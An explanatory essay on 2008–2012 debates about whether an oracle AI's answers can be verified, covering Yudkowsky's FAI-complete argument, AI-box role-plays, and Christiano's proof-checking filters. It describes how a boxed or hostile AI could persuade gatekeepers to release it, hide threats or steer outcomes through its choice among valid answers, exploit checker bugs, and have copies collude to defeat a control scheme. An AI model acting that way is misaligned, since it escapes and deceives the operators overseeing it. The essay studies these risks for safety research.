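# Early objections that an oracle AI's answers to open-ended questions cannot be verified

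## What an oracle AI is, and what it means to check an answer

An oracle AI is a proposed AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Most writers who discuss it imagine a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, running on a sealed machine and exchanging text with a few operators. They proposed it in response to a general fear that a very capable AI whose goals differ from ours could do enormous damage in pursuing them. An oracle would only give advice, and people would decide what to do with it.

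Between about 2008 and 2014, a small group of writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg, Nick Bostrom and Holden Karnofsky, discussed a problem with that last step: how people can tell whether an answer is true, and whether acting on it is safe, if the machine knows far more than they do. Some answers are easy to check, but open-ended questions, such as those about strategy or institutions, have no agreed procedure for deciding whether an answer is right.

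### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two other designs, genies and sovereigns. According to the researcher Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. If asked about a disease, an oracle would print the formula for a medicine, and a genie would make and distribute the medicine. A sovereign might set about curing the disease without being asked.

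Each design could more or less imitate the others, so Bostrom treats them as different approaches to keeping control rather than different levels of ability. Arbital's *Oracle*, an encyclopedia entry on AI safety, classes oracles as a subtype of genie, which makes sense if answering a question counts as carrying out a command. An oracle whose operators do everything it recommends is, for practical purposes, a genie that acts through people.

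The word "oracle" has a different meaning in complexity theory, where it refers to an imaginary black box that returns the right answer to a certain class of problem in a single step. Its answers are right by definition, which nobody can assume about an oracle AI's answers.

### Where the idea came from, and why it looked safe

The idea of an oracle AI predates the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued against a version he attributed to the engineer Eric Drexler, in which people would confine a superhuman machine and examine its results so that they could use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He supposed that anyone in that position could, within a few years of the prisoner's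 time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The EA Forum's entry also credits him, but adds "apparently". By December 2005 the word was familiar enough on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, for a member, Michael Wilson, to describe building an oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred" might be too strong, then explained the option's appeal.

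The alternative Bostrom had in mind was Friendly AI, a term that Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used for an AI whose goals reliably lead it to act well for humanity. Yudkowsky's plan at the time was to build a machine that would work out what humanity would want on fuller reflection and remake the world accordingly. Bostrom thought it looked easier to specify a goal such as finding the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using particular circuits and sources of information, and printing it on ten pages. Somebody would first have to find safe rules against crude disasters, such as the machine turning the universe into computer hardware. People could then ask for drugs to cure cancer, or for advice on building more ambitious AI, before committing themselves to anything.

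*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, adds a political argument. Libertarians, communists, environmentalists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI and call the result safe, but all of them could agree that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. The argument is more convincing about containment than about accuracy, because a libertarian and a communist can agree on whether a machine has escaped but would probably quarrel over whether its advice on property law was accurate.

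Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a published conversation with the donor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) that anyone able to design a computer that calculates the results of possible actions could also design it to report those results instead of acting on them. Others went further and supposed that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals at all. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that picking one good answer out of all possible answers already requires goal-directed search, so the machine must have goals somewhere in it.

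Boxing means keeping an AI physically and informationally confined, so that it can act only through a narrow channel to its operators. *Risks and mitigation strategies* suggests a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), high explosives controlled by a willing gatekeeper, and a surrounding concrete bunker. Crude measures like these are the strong part of the proposal, since a machine without limbs cannot break through a wall. But an oracle is useful only if its answers leave the bunker, and because confinement does not separate good answers from bad ones, somebody has to check them.

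### Ways of checking

The possible ways to check an oracle AI's answer can be sorted into six kinds, which differ in how much they require of the person checking. This sorting was done afterwards, and the early writers did not work from a list.

A mechanical check is a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without requiring judgement or trust in the answer's source. The standard example is a proof checker, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks whether every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

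Recomputation means working out the answer again by another method. If an oracle supplies next year's tide tables, a harbour authority can run its own software and compare the results. This only works for questions that people could have answered without the oracle. Asking such questions is a poor use of an oracle, but a decent way to find out whether it is reliable.

A test or experiment can check more answers. A chemist who could never have designed Bostrom's cancer drug can still give it to patients and count the survivors. But the test is limited by what the chemist measures and for how long, so a drug whose harm appears after twenty years will pass a five-year trial. *Risks and mitigation strategies* raises a worse version of this problem, in which an oracle supplies brilliant technology that contains undetectable "poison pills".

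When a proposal can't be tested in a laboratory, people can sometimes try it and then undo it. A city can run a new bus timetable for three months and then restore the old one. Being able to reverse a trial protects people only if the assumption that it has no permanent effects is correct.

Expert judgement asks specialists to read the answer and decide whether it is sound. They can be good at this, and referees do catch errors in proofs they could not have devised themselves. But the verdict depends on what they know, how much time they have and how persuasively the answer is written.

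The last basis for accepting an answer is trust in its source, which is how most people know most of what they know. Patients trust a doctor because of the doctor's record, because they roughly understand the doctor's motives, and because they can consult other doctors. To trust an oracle, people would have to rely on its record with questions they could check, or on knowledge of its goals. In the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky described the best version he could imagine, a "Friendly Oracle AI" that examines the distant effects of its own answers and can refuse to give them. People could take the word of such a machine, but they would first have to do all the hard work of building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote that about once a year he asked himself how much extra safety the restriction to answering questions would then add.

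### Two questions to put to an oracle

People check answers in the hope that confirming one takes less work than finding it. Writers on the subject call these tasks verification and generation, and factoring shows how much the work can differ. Anybody can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 on paper in a minute and get 2,021,027. (A prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly.) Finding the two primes from 2,021,027 takes longer. The plain method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one divides it exactly, which first happens at the 169th prime. That takes 169 divisions, compared with one multiplication to confirm the answer.

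The gap widens quickly as the primes get larger. For two primes of 300 digits each, schoolbook multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit products, which a computer finishes in an instant. The plain search would require trying more than 10^296 primes. Cleverer methods are far faster, but no published method lets ordinary computers factor a well-chosen number of this size in a practical amount of time.

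If an oracle printed the two primes, its operators could confirm them at once, whatever its motives. Grace's summary includes Bostrom's point that an oracle may be useful even when its goals are not aligned with those of its users. Factoring is about as clear an example as there is, because the question itself defines what counts as a correct answer.

Suppose instead that a government asks how to reorganise its economy so that people will be better off in thirty years, and receives a four-hundred-page plan. Clerks can check the arithmetic and the figures for steel output, and a forecast of next spring's unemployment can be checked next spring. The plan as a whole is harder to check. A mechanical check would need a formal statement of "better off", and people who disagree about taxes also disagree about what that means. Recomputation would need a model of the economy that economists already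 trust over thirty years. A proper experiment would need an identical second country that changed nothing. A pilot scheme in one province would show something, but probably little about the national currency or the general level of wages. Some changes, such as closing a steelworks, would also be hard to reverse if the government changed its mind.

The remaining checks are expert judgement and trust, where the oracle's advantage over its readers matters most. Grace saw a similar difficulty in Bostrom's suggestion that a genie might describe its plans before carrying them out. The description has to be short and can't cover everything about the future, so the listener depends on the machine to pick out the details that matter. If the machine is simply wrong about what people value, it may fail to identify those details.

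Some questions are more open-ended than others. The LessWrong wiki has a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, that includes a "predictor", which turns a body of data into probabilities for future data, and an "advisor", which works out what we ought to do. People can check a prediction against the event, if they can wait for it, but no event shows as definitely whether advice was right. Thirty years after an economic plan was adopted, economists could still argue about whether another plan would have done better.

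### Four different failures

Vinge's prisoner offers "helpful advice", a phrase that is ambiguous in a way that recurs in the later literature. The advice might be false, it might be true but have a consequence the jailers missed, or it might just persuade them to change their minds. These are separate problems, and another arises even when the check works perfectly.

In the simplest case, people cannot tell whether an oracle's answer is true. If an oracle reports that a new pension law will keep the state solvent until 2080, nobody can confirm or refute it. A perfectly honest oracle would pose the same problem, because it comes from the limits on what people can find out.

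An answer can also be true and unsafe to act on. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that would work. Wilson had objected more broadly in 2005 that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it reshape the world through them. Bostrom agreed that somebody would have to limit the right to ask questions. A mechanical check gives no protection here, because it tests whether an answer is correct, not whether anyone should have it. For example, multiplying two primes can confirm that an oracle factored a number correctly, but some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring, so the correct primes may let someone read another person's private correspondence.

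Sometimes operators carry out a check correctly but test the wrong statement. Suppose they want the prime factors of 1,001, and the oracle prints 7 and 143. They multiply the two numbers, get 1,001 and accept the answer. But 143 is 11 times 13, so it is not prime, and the multiplication could not have shown that. The difference between the formal statement people checked and what they wanted to be true is called the specification gap. With small numbers, the gap is easy to spot and close.

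Finally, the answer may mislead the person checking it. For example, a reviewer might read a long, fluent and reassuring report on a reactor design and approve a plant that she would have rejected from the figures alone. In the debate over oracles, the familiar form of this worry comes from role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. He typed the part of a boxed AI and, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies*, persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, a gatekeeper who merely accepted a dangerous blueprint had not lost, so the role-plays are relevant to persuasion but hardly to the other three failures.

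A precaution against one failure may do nothing about another, or make it worse. *Risks and mitigation strategies* proposes to slow down persuasion by restricting the oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined". This leaves little room for rhetoric, although the paper concedes that the oracle could still steer people through the content of its answers. The restriction also removes most of what an expert would want to examine. A government that asks whether its reform will work and receives only "yes" has even less to check than it had with the four hundred pages.

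## 2008: Yudkowsky on asking an oracle for a safe AI

In August 2008, Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that asking an oracle how to build a safe AI would save no work, because people would already have to know how to build a safe AI before they could build an oracle that answered the question properly. Help in building a better AI was the most ambitious request anyone proposed to make of an oracle, and Bostrom had mentioned advice of this kind in 2005. If an oracle could supply the design of an AI that people could safely let loose, nobody would have to work out the design unaided. Yudkowsky's essay followed one from the day before on informal schemes for making an AI nice, such as rewarding it whenever people smile.

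### Why answering takes a search

Yudkowsky suspected that people thought an oracle didn't need goals because answering a question usually feels effortless. A woman who glances at her watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that she is pursuing a goal, but she does want to answer, in a small way, and she relies on a brain that evolution shaped and a watch that engineers designed.

An oracle's builders would have to supply all of that background themselves. With 3,000 characters to a page, and only 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are more than 10^42,900 possible texts as long as the ten-page answer that Bostrom imagined. Nearly all are gibberish, and most of the readable ones are wrong. A machine that regularly prints one of the few good ones is an optimization process, which Yudkowsky defined in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) as a system that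 hits small targets in large search spaces.

To answer hard questions, the machine would have to gather information, choose efficient methods and improve its own program. Pursuing these subgoals could have effects that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky's crudest example was a machine that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions, because those are quick to answer.

A commenter named Shane proposed a machine that would only take in data, combine them into one huge probability distribution and stop. People could then look up the probability of one event given another. Shane compared it to an enormous version of gzip, which compresses files by finding patterns in them. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent system like this would have to discover and run programs that model its surroundings. If somebody asked what a typical unfriendly AI would do, the model might contain a running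 unfriendly AI, which could exploit a flaw in the software around it or tempt the person reading the output.

Shane accepted that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, and proposed a narrower statistical method instead. Yudkowsky asked whether that method could infer Newton's laws. Shane guessed that in its plain form it could not, though a vast machine of this type might still make money by predicting financial markets. They did not settle whether powerful prediction needs goals. Shane had made the machine safer by giving up much of what people wanted from an oracle, including the ability to ask it for the code of a safe AI.

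### The "FAI-complete" argument

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if a program would need human-like general intelligence to solve it. A common example is translating a novel well. Yudkowsky coined the parallel term "FAI-complete" for a system that cannot be built without solving Friendly AI (FAI). He wrote that an oracle must be FAI-complete if people can ask it, in plain English, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?"

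He stated this in one sentence and did not spell out the steps. Reconstructed from the rest of the essay, the argument is roughly this:

1. The question doesn't define "the right thing", so the oracle has to supply a meaning.
2. It has to be the meaning people intend, in enough detail to distinguish code that does right from code that nearly does.
3. An oracle will not arrive at that meaning merely by becoming good at predicting the world, because moral categories don't follow the boundaries that are useful for prediction.
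4. The builders must therefore have given the oracle the meaning, or a reliable way of working it out.
5. Doing so is the central difficulty of Friendly AI, so the builders have overcome it before they ask the question.

Yudkowsky supported the claim about moral categories with the scheme for rewarding smiles. A designer who has human faces in mind is indignant at the suggestion that a superintelligence might count a microscopic smiley face as a smile, because to the designer it plainly isn't one. The distinction depends on how the designer classifies things, and another mind could classify them differently.

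This seems to be the weakest premise. People act on their moral judgements, so a machine that predicts people well must also be able to predict what they will call right. One of Yudkowsky's own examples counts against the premise. He wrote that if Charles Babbage had lived before Copernicus, and programmers of the time had built a general AI, it would not have had to believe forever that the Sun went round the Earth, provided the programmers understood inference rather better than astronomy. An oracle might similarly learn what people mean by "right" from evidence about people.

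The builders would still have to say which evidence counts. What people call right may differ between today, after a year's thought, and after a long conversation with the oracle. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form, in which the builders don't have to write out all of morality by hand but do have to specify accurately what the machine should learn it from.

### Understanding, sharing and checking

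Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the oracle must share human values. A historian can list the acts that a medieval church lawyer would have condemned without personally condemning any of them. Yudkowsky had himself warned against confusing ability with motive, an error he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone concludes that the future will be full of cheesecakes the size of cities because a superintelligence could build them, without asking whether it would have any motive to. Similarly, a machine could know what is right and have no motive to do it.

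The oracle might also understand the question perfectly but have some other aim, and so could print different code. People could rely on its answer without checking it only if its goal was to answer questions as the questioners meant them. *Dreams of Friendliness* treated that goal as a difficult Friendly AI problem in its own right. It is a narrower requirement than sharing everything people care about.

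The argument also does not show that people could not check the code. "FAI-complete" describes what an oracle needs to answer correctly, which may be more than people need to recognise a correct answer. For example, an oracle must be very good at factoring to factor a large number, but people can check its answer by multiplying the factors. If a comparable check existed for code that "always does the right thing", people could ask an oracle they distrusted for such code and reject every answer that failed. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would need human questioners if the oracle already knew what people should ask, and suggested simply unleashing its "should function". One answer is that people might want to inspect the function before unleashing it.

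The oracle's answer would be hard to check. A mechanical check would need a formal definition of "always does the right thing", and people wanted to ask in English because nobody had one. Testing the code is little better, since an AI that behaves well in a laboratory might behave differently once it had more power, and by then people might be unable to switch it off.

One commenter saw the same danger in much more ordinary requests. If someone asks how to harvest grain more efficiently, the oracle might tell them to build a robot and supply the specifications and the program. Anyone who runs the program may have let the AI out of its box. Forbidding questions that involve computers would avoid this, but would limit the oracle to questions about a shrinking part of the world.

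So Yudkowsky may have been right that asking for the code saves little work, but partly for a reason he did not give in the essay. Whoever checks the answer needs a specification, and writing it is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. More limited properties are easier to specify. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, and notes that people can validate such proofs whatever the system's goals. This works for a rule that can be stated exactly, such as a limit on boiler pressure, but it does not provide a definition of the right thing.

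### Powers that no human could have invented

Yudkowsky came closer to the practical problem of using an oracle's answers when he discussed nuclear weapons. Politicians can launch weapons they could not have invented, and he doubted that giving physicists the political power would be better. Modern civilisation, he wrote, has many people "casting spells that they couldn't have written themselves". He didn't say that this should stop, but he had little confidence in people using merely human strategies to direct powers that no human could have invented.

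Yudkowsky mostly worried that people would use a working invention badly or miss its distant effects, which is a different objection from saying that they cannot verify an answer. A president who could not design a bomb can still know very well what it would do to a city. The worry bears on verification when an invention is so unfamiliar that its users don't know which effects to look for.

Yudkowsky asked whether the oracle would think about the consequences of its answers and care about them as people do, so that it could warn its users if they were about to lose something valuable. He did not propose that people get better at looking for such problems themselves. A fully Friendly AI acting in the world would manage the consequences itself. The essay is mainly about what the machine must contain, and it addresses verification only indirectly, as work people would have to do if the machine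 lacked those things.

Years later, two commenters on the essay argued about verification more directly. The first described two rooms that receive scientific questions on slips of paper, with an oracle in one and a team of scientists in the other. This commenter asked why anyone should call the oracle's room dangerous if both rooms return the same answers. The second commenter replied that scientists generally want to live, so a scientist who noticed that a new protein was dangerous might not develop it, while an oracle might meet the request exactly without mentioning the danger.

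The first commenter thought people could cope with this, because users of databases and search engines already know they have to supply the context themselves. The second answered that scrutiny does not help if people cannot recognise the danger. That is true, but it assumes the hardest case. Biologists could catch some dangers by testing a protein on cells and animals, without knowing anything about the oracle's motives. They would have less reason to trust the protein than one designed by a colleague, because they could not assume that the oracle had tried to avoid killing them.

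### How much safety an oracle stage might add

The first commenter on the essay asked whether making the first Friendly AI an oracle would be a worthwhile precaution, or like adding two bits of safety to the fifty that the theory already provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits reduce it to about one in 10^15, and two more divide that by four. Yudkowsky did not settle how much safety the precaution would add. He was willing to keep reconsidering the idea, partly because he rarely disagreed lightly with Bostrom. But he insisted that the builders would still need all of the theory and proofs, and that the AI would still need its full understanding of "should".

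The precaution looks trivial in the commenter's figures because the commenter assumes an excellent theory. If the theory instead left a one-in-eight chance of disaster, two more bits would reduce it to one in thirty-two, which most people would consider well worthwhile. But an oracle depends on the same theory, so a mistake that made the unrestricted AI dangerous might also remove the extra protection.

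Another commenter suggested that a Friendly Oracle, built first, could review the plans for an unrestricted Friendly AI. A bug that would be catastrophic in the unrestricted machine might do little harm in the oracle, and the oracle could point it out. Someone who had recently lost faith in oracles doubted that one would get the goal only partly right. To be useful, it would have to get closer to the correct goal than people could on their own, and a machine that got that close would probably reach it. Even if the review worked, people would need a way to tell a complete list of bugs from one that omitted the worst.

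A commenter named Peter complained that Yudkowsky had not tried to evaluate the best version of the proposal. He asked whether Bostrom's oracle would use English or a language as precise as computer software, and whether its operators would restrict the questions. He imagined a range of machines, with an ordinary tool for verifying software at one end. Yudkowsky replied that the best version was the Friendly Oracle AI. That doesn't quite answer Peter, because the FAI-complete argument applies to an oracle that accepts vague questions in English. A machine that accepted only formal questions could be useful without any definition of "the right thing".

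Bostrom commented on the disagreement that he still thought, as he had in 2005, that specifying constraints against crude disasters might be substantially easier than solving Friendliness in general. He was not at all sure that it was easier, but he had not yet heard an argument that persuaded him it wasn't.

Yudkowsky doubted this because "no side effects" is much harder to define than it sounds. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and tiny disturbances can eventually have large results, so an AI could not obey an order to affect nothing except through its answers. Somebody would have to specify which effects count, which he expected to be hard too, although he did not claim that building an oracle was impossible. Even Wilson, whose criticism Bostrom had answered on SL4 in 2005, thought that sufficiently moral and cautious researchers who built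 and used an oracle in secret would probably reduce the risk of a Friendly AI project. The disagreement was about how much of the theory an oracle would let people postpone, which nobody could measure.

### What Yudkowsky thought engineers could prove

The proofs Yudkowsky refused to skip were probably the kind he described in his 2008 chapter. He began with the computer science result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that she can show will carry at least a 30-ton lorry, without predicting whether any given heap of steel would.

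Engineers and computers share the work of constructing a proof for a chip with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the next lemma, an intermediate result in the full proof. A complicated program then constructs a formal proof of the lemma, and a simple program checks every step. Yudkowsky admired the method because a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas a person reading ten billion steps would probably miss an error. It doesn't matter how obscure the complicated program is, because only the simple one has to be trustworthy.

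He suggested that an AI might use a similar method when it rewrote its own code. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he imagined an oracle making a billion such changes. If each change had an independent one in a hundred million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of the goals surviving all billion changes would be about one in 22,000. Ordinary testing could hardly make each change safe enough, but a proof might. Yudkowsky hoped that this was one way an AI could remain "knowably stable in its goals", but he did not work the idea out.

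In this scheme, the AI produces the proof for its own use, to make sure its next version will have the same goals. People could run the same simple checker on code from an oracle if they had a formal statement of what they wanted. But a proof that goals will not change is just as valid when the goals are bad.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways an attempt at Friendly AI could fail: technical failure, in which the builders misunderstand how their own code works, and philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing and it works as planned. As an example of the second, he described someone who programs an AI to establish communism, or some other favourite political system, sincerely believing that people will be happy under it. Engineers might prove that the machine would carry out the programme faithfully, but this would not show whether people would be happy. Theёxample has the same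 specification gap as the factors of 1,001, on a much larger scale.

To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army, while warning that it might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, using half of their two hundred photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their check missed this because the photographs they kept back had the same flaw as the ones they used for training. A formal proof would not have helped unless somebody had first defined in mathematical terms what a picture of a tank is.

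A proof about a design may also not apply to the machine that people build. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's approach, argues that any working AI would have to differ greatly from the mathematically perfect theory behind it, and that a future proof of friendliness "may simply be wrong". A mechanical checker can rule out faulty steps in such a proof, but it cannot establish whether the proof's definitions fit the world.

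Yudkowsky did not expect people to predict a superior machine's answers. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play at least as well as that player, so people who ask for a really good answer give up the ability to know it in advance. He wrote that they can still say what the question is. That is enough in chess, because the rules define checkmate and a beginner can confirm it on the board, but people who ask for an AI that always does the right thing have not yet fully specified the question.

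## 2010 to 2012: Accepting only answers that come with a proof

In December 2010, Paul Christiano proposed asking an untrusted AI only questions whose answers a simple program can check. Christiano, who described himself as a cryptographer rather than an AI researcher, set out the idea in two posts on the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky had mostly asked what an oracle must contain before people could rely on it, whereas Christiano asked how much people could get from a machine whose goals were bad. He wrote that he would much rather nobody ever came close to building such a machine, but he thought somebody might, and that it was worth working out beforehand what people could do with it.

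### Letting a program read the answer first

The first post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, is mostly about containment. It supposes that researchers have some notion of a "certifiably friendly" AI, meaning one whose friendliness a program can verify automatically. The operators ask an untrusted AI to write the code for such a machine, and a filter examines the code before it can affect anything outside the box. Readers objected that certifying friendliness was probably incredibly difficult. Christiano agreed, but expected it to be easier than designing a friendly AI, and added that the filter would also work for more modest problems. For example, he suggested in the comments that the AI could be asked to explain some physical data with a short program that predicts them. The filter could run the program, compare its predictions with the data and measure its length.

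The second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, starts from these modest problems. Christiano called them constraint satisfaction problems, in which the task is to find a message that meets several conditions at once and a computer can check every condition. One of his examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

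1. People write down the conditions in a formal language.
2. The AI sends a candidate answer to the filter.
3. The filter checks the answer against each condition.
4. If the answer meets them all, the filter passes it on, and otherwise deletes it.

The third step doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, because if the AI sends a false proof, the filter deletes it and the operators lose only some time.

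One commenter objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem made it impossible for any such filter to be secure. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, can do ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer can check, then it contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A program that looks for a proof of one of these statements may therefore search forever. But as several people replied, a proof checker only reads a finite list of lines and accepts or rejects it, without searching for a proof.

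Bugs in the checker are a more practical worry. Another commenter had assumed that very good programmers make about one error in every million lines of code, but raised the estimate to one in 10,000 after looking at some evidence. At that rate, a 500-line checker would have roughly a one in twenty chance of containing an error. That would be acceptable for ordinary software, but it is worrying if a superintelligence is looking for the error.

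### What the AI can still choose

A filter can ensure that an answer meets the conditions, but several answers may meet them. If operators ask for a machine design and 1,000 possible designs would pass, an AI that knows all of them decides which one the operators see. This gives the AI about 10 bits of choice, since ten yes-or-no choices can pick out one of 1,024 things.

This matters if the designs differ in some way that the conditions don't cover. If one of the 1,000 has a fatal flaw, an operator picking at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it, but a hostile AI would choose it every time. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a reader called jimrandomh described the danger as an answer that is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you".

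Most useful questions would leave far more than 10 bits. A proof checker, for example, ignores the names of variables. If a proof introduces variables in 200 places and could use any of 32 names in each, the names alone provide 1,000 bits of choice, enough for 125 characters of text. Christiano warned that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain an encoded threat, and that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

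Some questions leave an AI almost no choice in how to answer correctly. A product of two different primes can be factored into primes in only one way, so the AI can choose only which prime to print first, and asking for the smaller one first removes that choice. *Cryptographic Boxes* recommends the filter most confidently for problems of this kind, which have "a unique and verifiably correct answer".

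Christiano also tried to stop the AI from choosing among answers when many were valid. In his scheme, the AI sends its answer to the filter, which shows people only whether the answer passed. The filter always gives this result at a fixed time, so that the AI can't send a message by varying how long it takes to answer. The operators then work out the answer by asking a series of questions, each to a fresh copy of the AI.

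Suppose the only valid answers are 0110, 1010 and 1100. The operators ask for a valid answer beginning with 0, and the filter reports that the AI has found one. They ask for one beginning with 00 and get a no, so the second digit must be 1. They get another no for 010, and a yes for 0110. They now have the valid answer that comes first in numerical order, and no copy of the AI has chosen it.

This method takes up to two questions for each digit, which is too many for a very long proof. Christiano described a faster version that would extract a proof a trillion digits long in about 80 questions. The operators first find the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. They then add random conditions, each met by about half the valid proofs. If there are 1,000 valid proofs, ten such conditions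 leave about one. Since the operators don't know how many valid proofs there are, they need about 40 more questions to find the right number of conditions. The last copy can then print its whole answer, because only one answer will pass.

A filter can confirm a yes but not a no, because its output is the same whether a copy withholds a valid answer or can't find one. In the small example, if every copy kept silent about any answer except 1100, the operators would end up with 1100 and couldn't tell that the copies had chosen it. Christiano meant to prevent this by rewarding each copy for a yes and destroying it for a no, so that it would always answer if it could. Yudkowsky replied that the copies might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do in the same position. Christiano argued for some time that a copy would gain nothing by sacrificing itself,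 but he later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

Choosing at random protects people from rare flaws, but Christiano pointed out that even a perfect version would not protect them from a flaw that most valid answers share. He imagined that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. A cure chosen without the AI's influence would then probably still be fatal, and the only remedy would be to add the condition that the cure must not wipe out humanity.

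### Proving the wrong statement

Missing conditions are easy to overlook, even in a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that the program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid, so a proof checker will accept it.

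A complete specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain each number exactly as many times as the input does. If the input is 7, 3, 3, 5, only 3, 3, 5, 7 passes. If the specification requires only ascending order and that every number in the output also appear in the input, the empty list passes. Also requiring every number in the input to appear in the output rules out the empty list, but a program could still return 3, 5, 7 and lose one of the threes.

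Closing the specification gap here also removed the AI's choice, but a specification without a gap can still leave the AI a choice. If a shop sorts its customers by surname, and ten pairs of customers share a surname, there are 1,024 correct orders, and the shop may not care which one it gets. The AI therefore has 10 bits of choice even though nobody made a mistake in the specification.

Anyone who tries the faulty sorting programs on four numbers will see what is wrong with them. Cryptographers have had more trouble with their specifications. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives several examples. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proved that nobody could decrypt messages in his new encryption system without being able to factor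 a certain large number. His colleague Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking its owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

In a small example of Rivest's attack, the owner publishes 77 and keeps its prime factors, 7 and 11, secret. People encrypt a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 100 and asks the owner to decrypt the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner replies with 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. A reply of 32 reveals 11 in the same way, but 10 and 67 reveal neither prime, so the attack works about half the time.

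Rabin's proof was still valid, and it explains why the attack works. It shows that anyone who can decrypt messages can also factor the number, so an owner who decrypts messages on request enables the requester to factor it. The formal definition of security had left out attackers who can request decryptions.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton described another suspicious specification in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010). Gerry Popek, whose team was trying to prove that the core of an operating system was secure, presented a fairly simple formula in a talk. He said the system could not leak information if a certain function satisfied the formula, and his team hoped to prove that it did within two years. Lipton asked whether he would like a proof now. Lipton had only just heard about the function, so any proof he could give on the spot would probably apply to almost every function,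 including those of systems that leak. Such a proof would be easy to find but would be little evidence that the system was secure.

### Wei Dai's worry

Wei Dai, a programmer with experience in cryptography, thought this history was a bad sign for anyone hoping to prove an AI safe. Karnofsky quoted his comment in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. Wei Dai feared that people would prove a design safe and then find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong formal definition of safety. Both happened often in cryptography, even after decades of work on methods for such proofs. He expected proofs about friendliness to be much harder, and thought there would not be decades to improve them.

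Christiano's filter is a fairly good answer to the fear that the proof might be wrong. MIRI gives the example of a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it. The cause was an error in a four-page proof written for human readers. If the proof had been written in a formal language, a proof checker would have caught the error.

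But a proof checker can't be used to check whether a definition captures what people mean by safety, and mistakes in the definition are more dangerous when the AI is untrusted. A human programmer asked to sort a list is unlikely to write a program that throws the list away, even if the specification allows it, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. An AI that only has to satisfy the specification has no such reason to avoid this loophole, and a hostile one would look for it. According to one comment on *Cryptographic Boxes*, a test of friendliness must have no false positives when a superhuman intelligence is searching for cases that fool it. Rejecting some good designs would matter much less, because the operators could ask for another.

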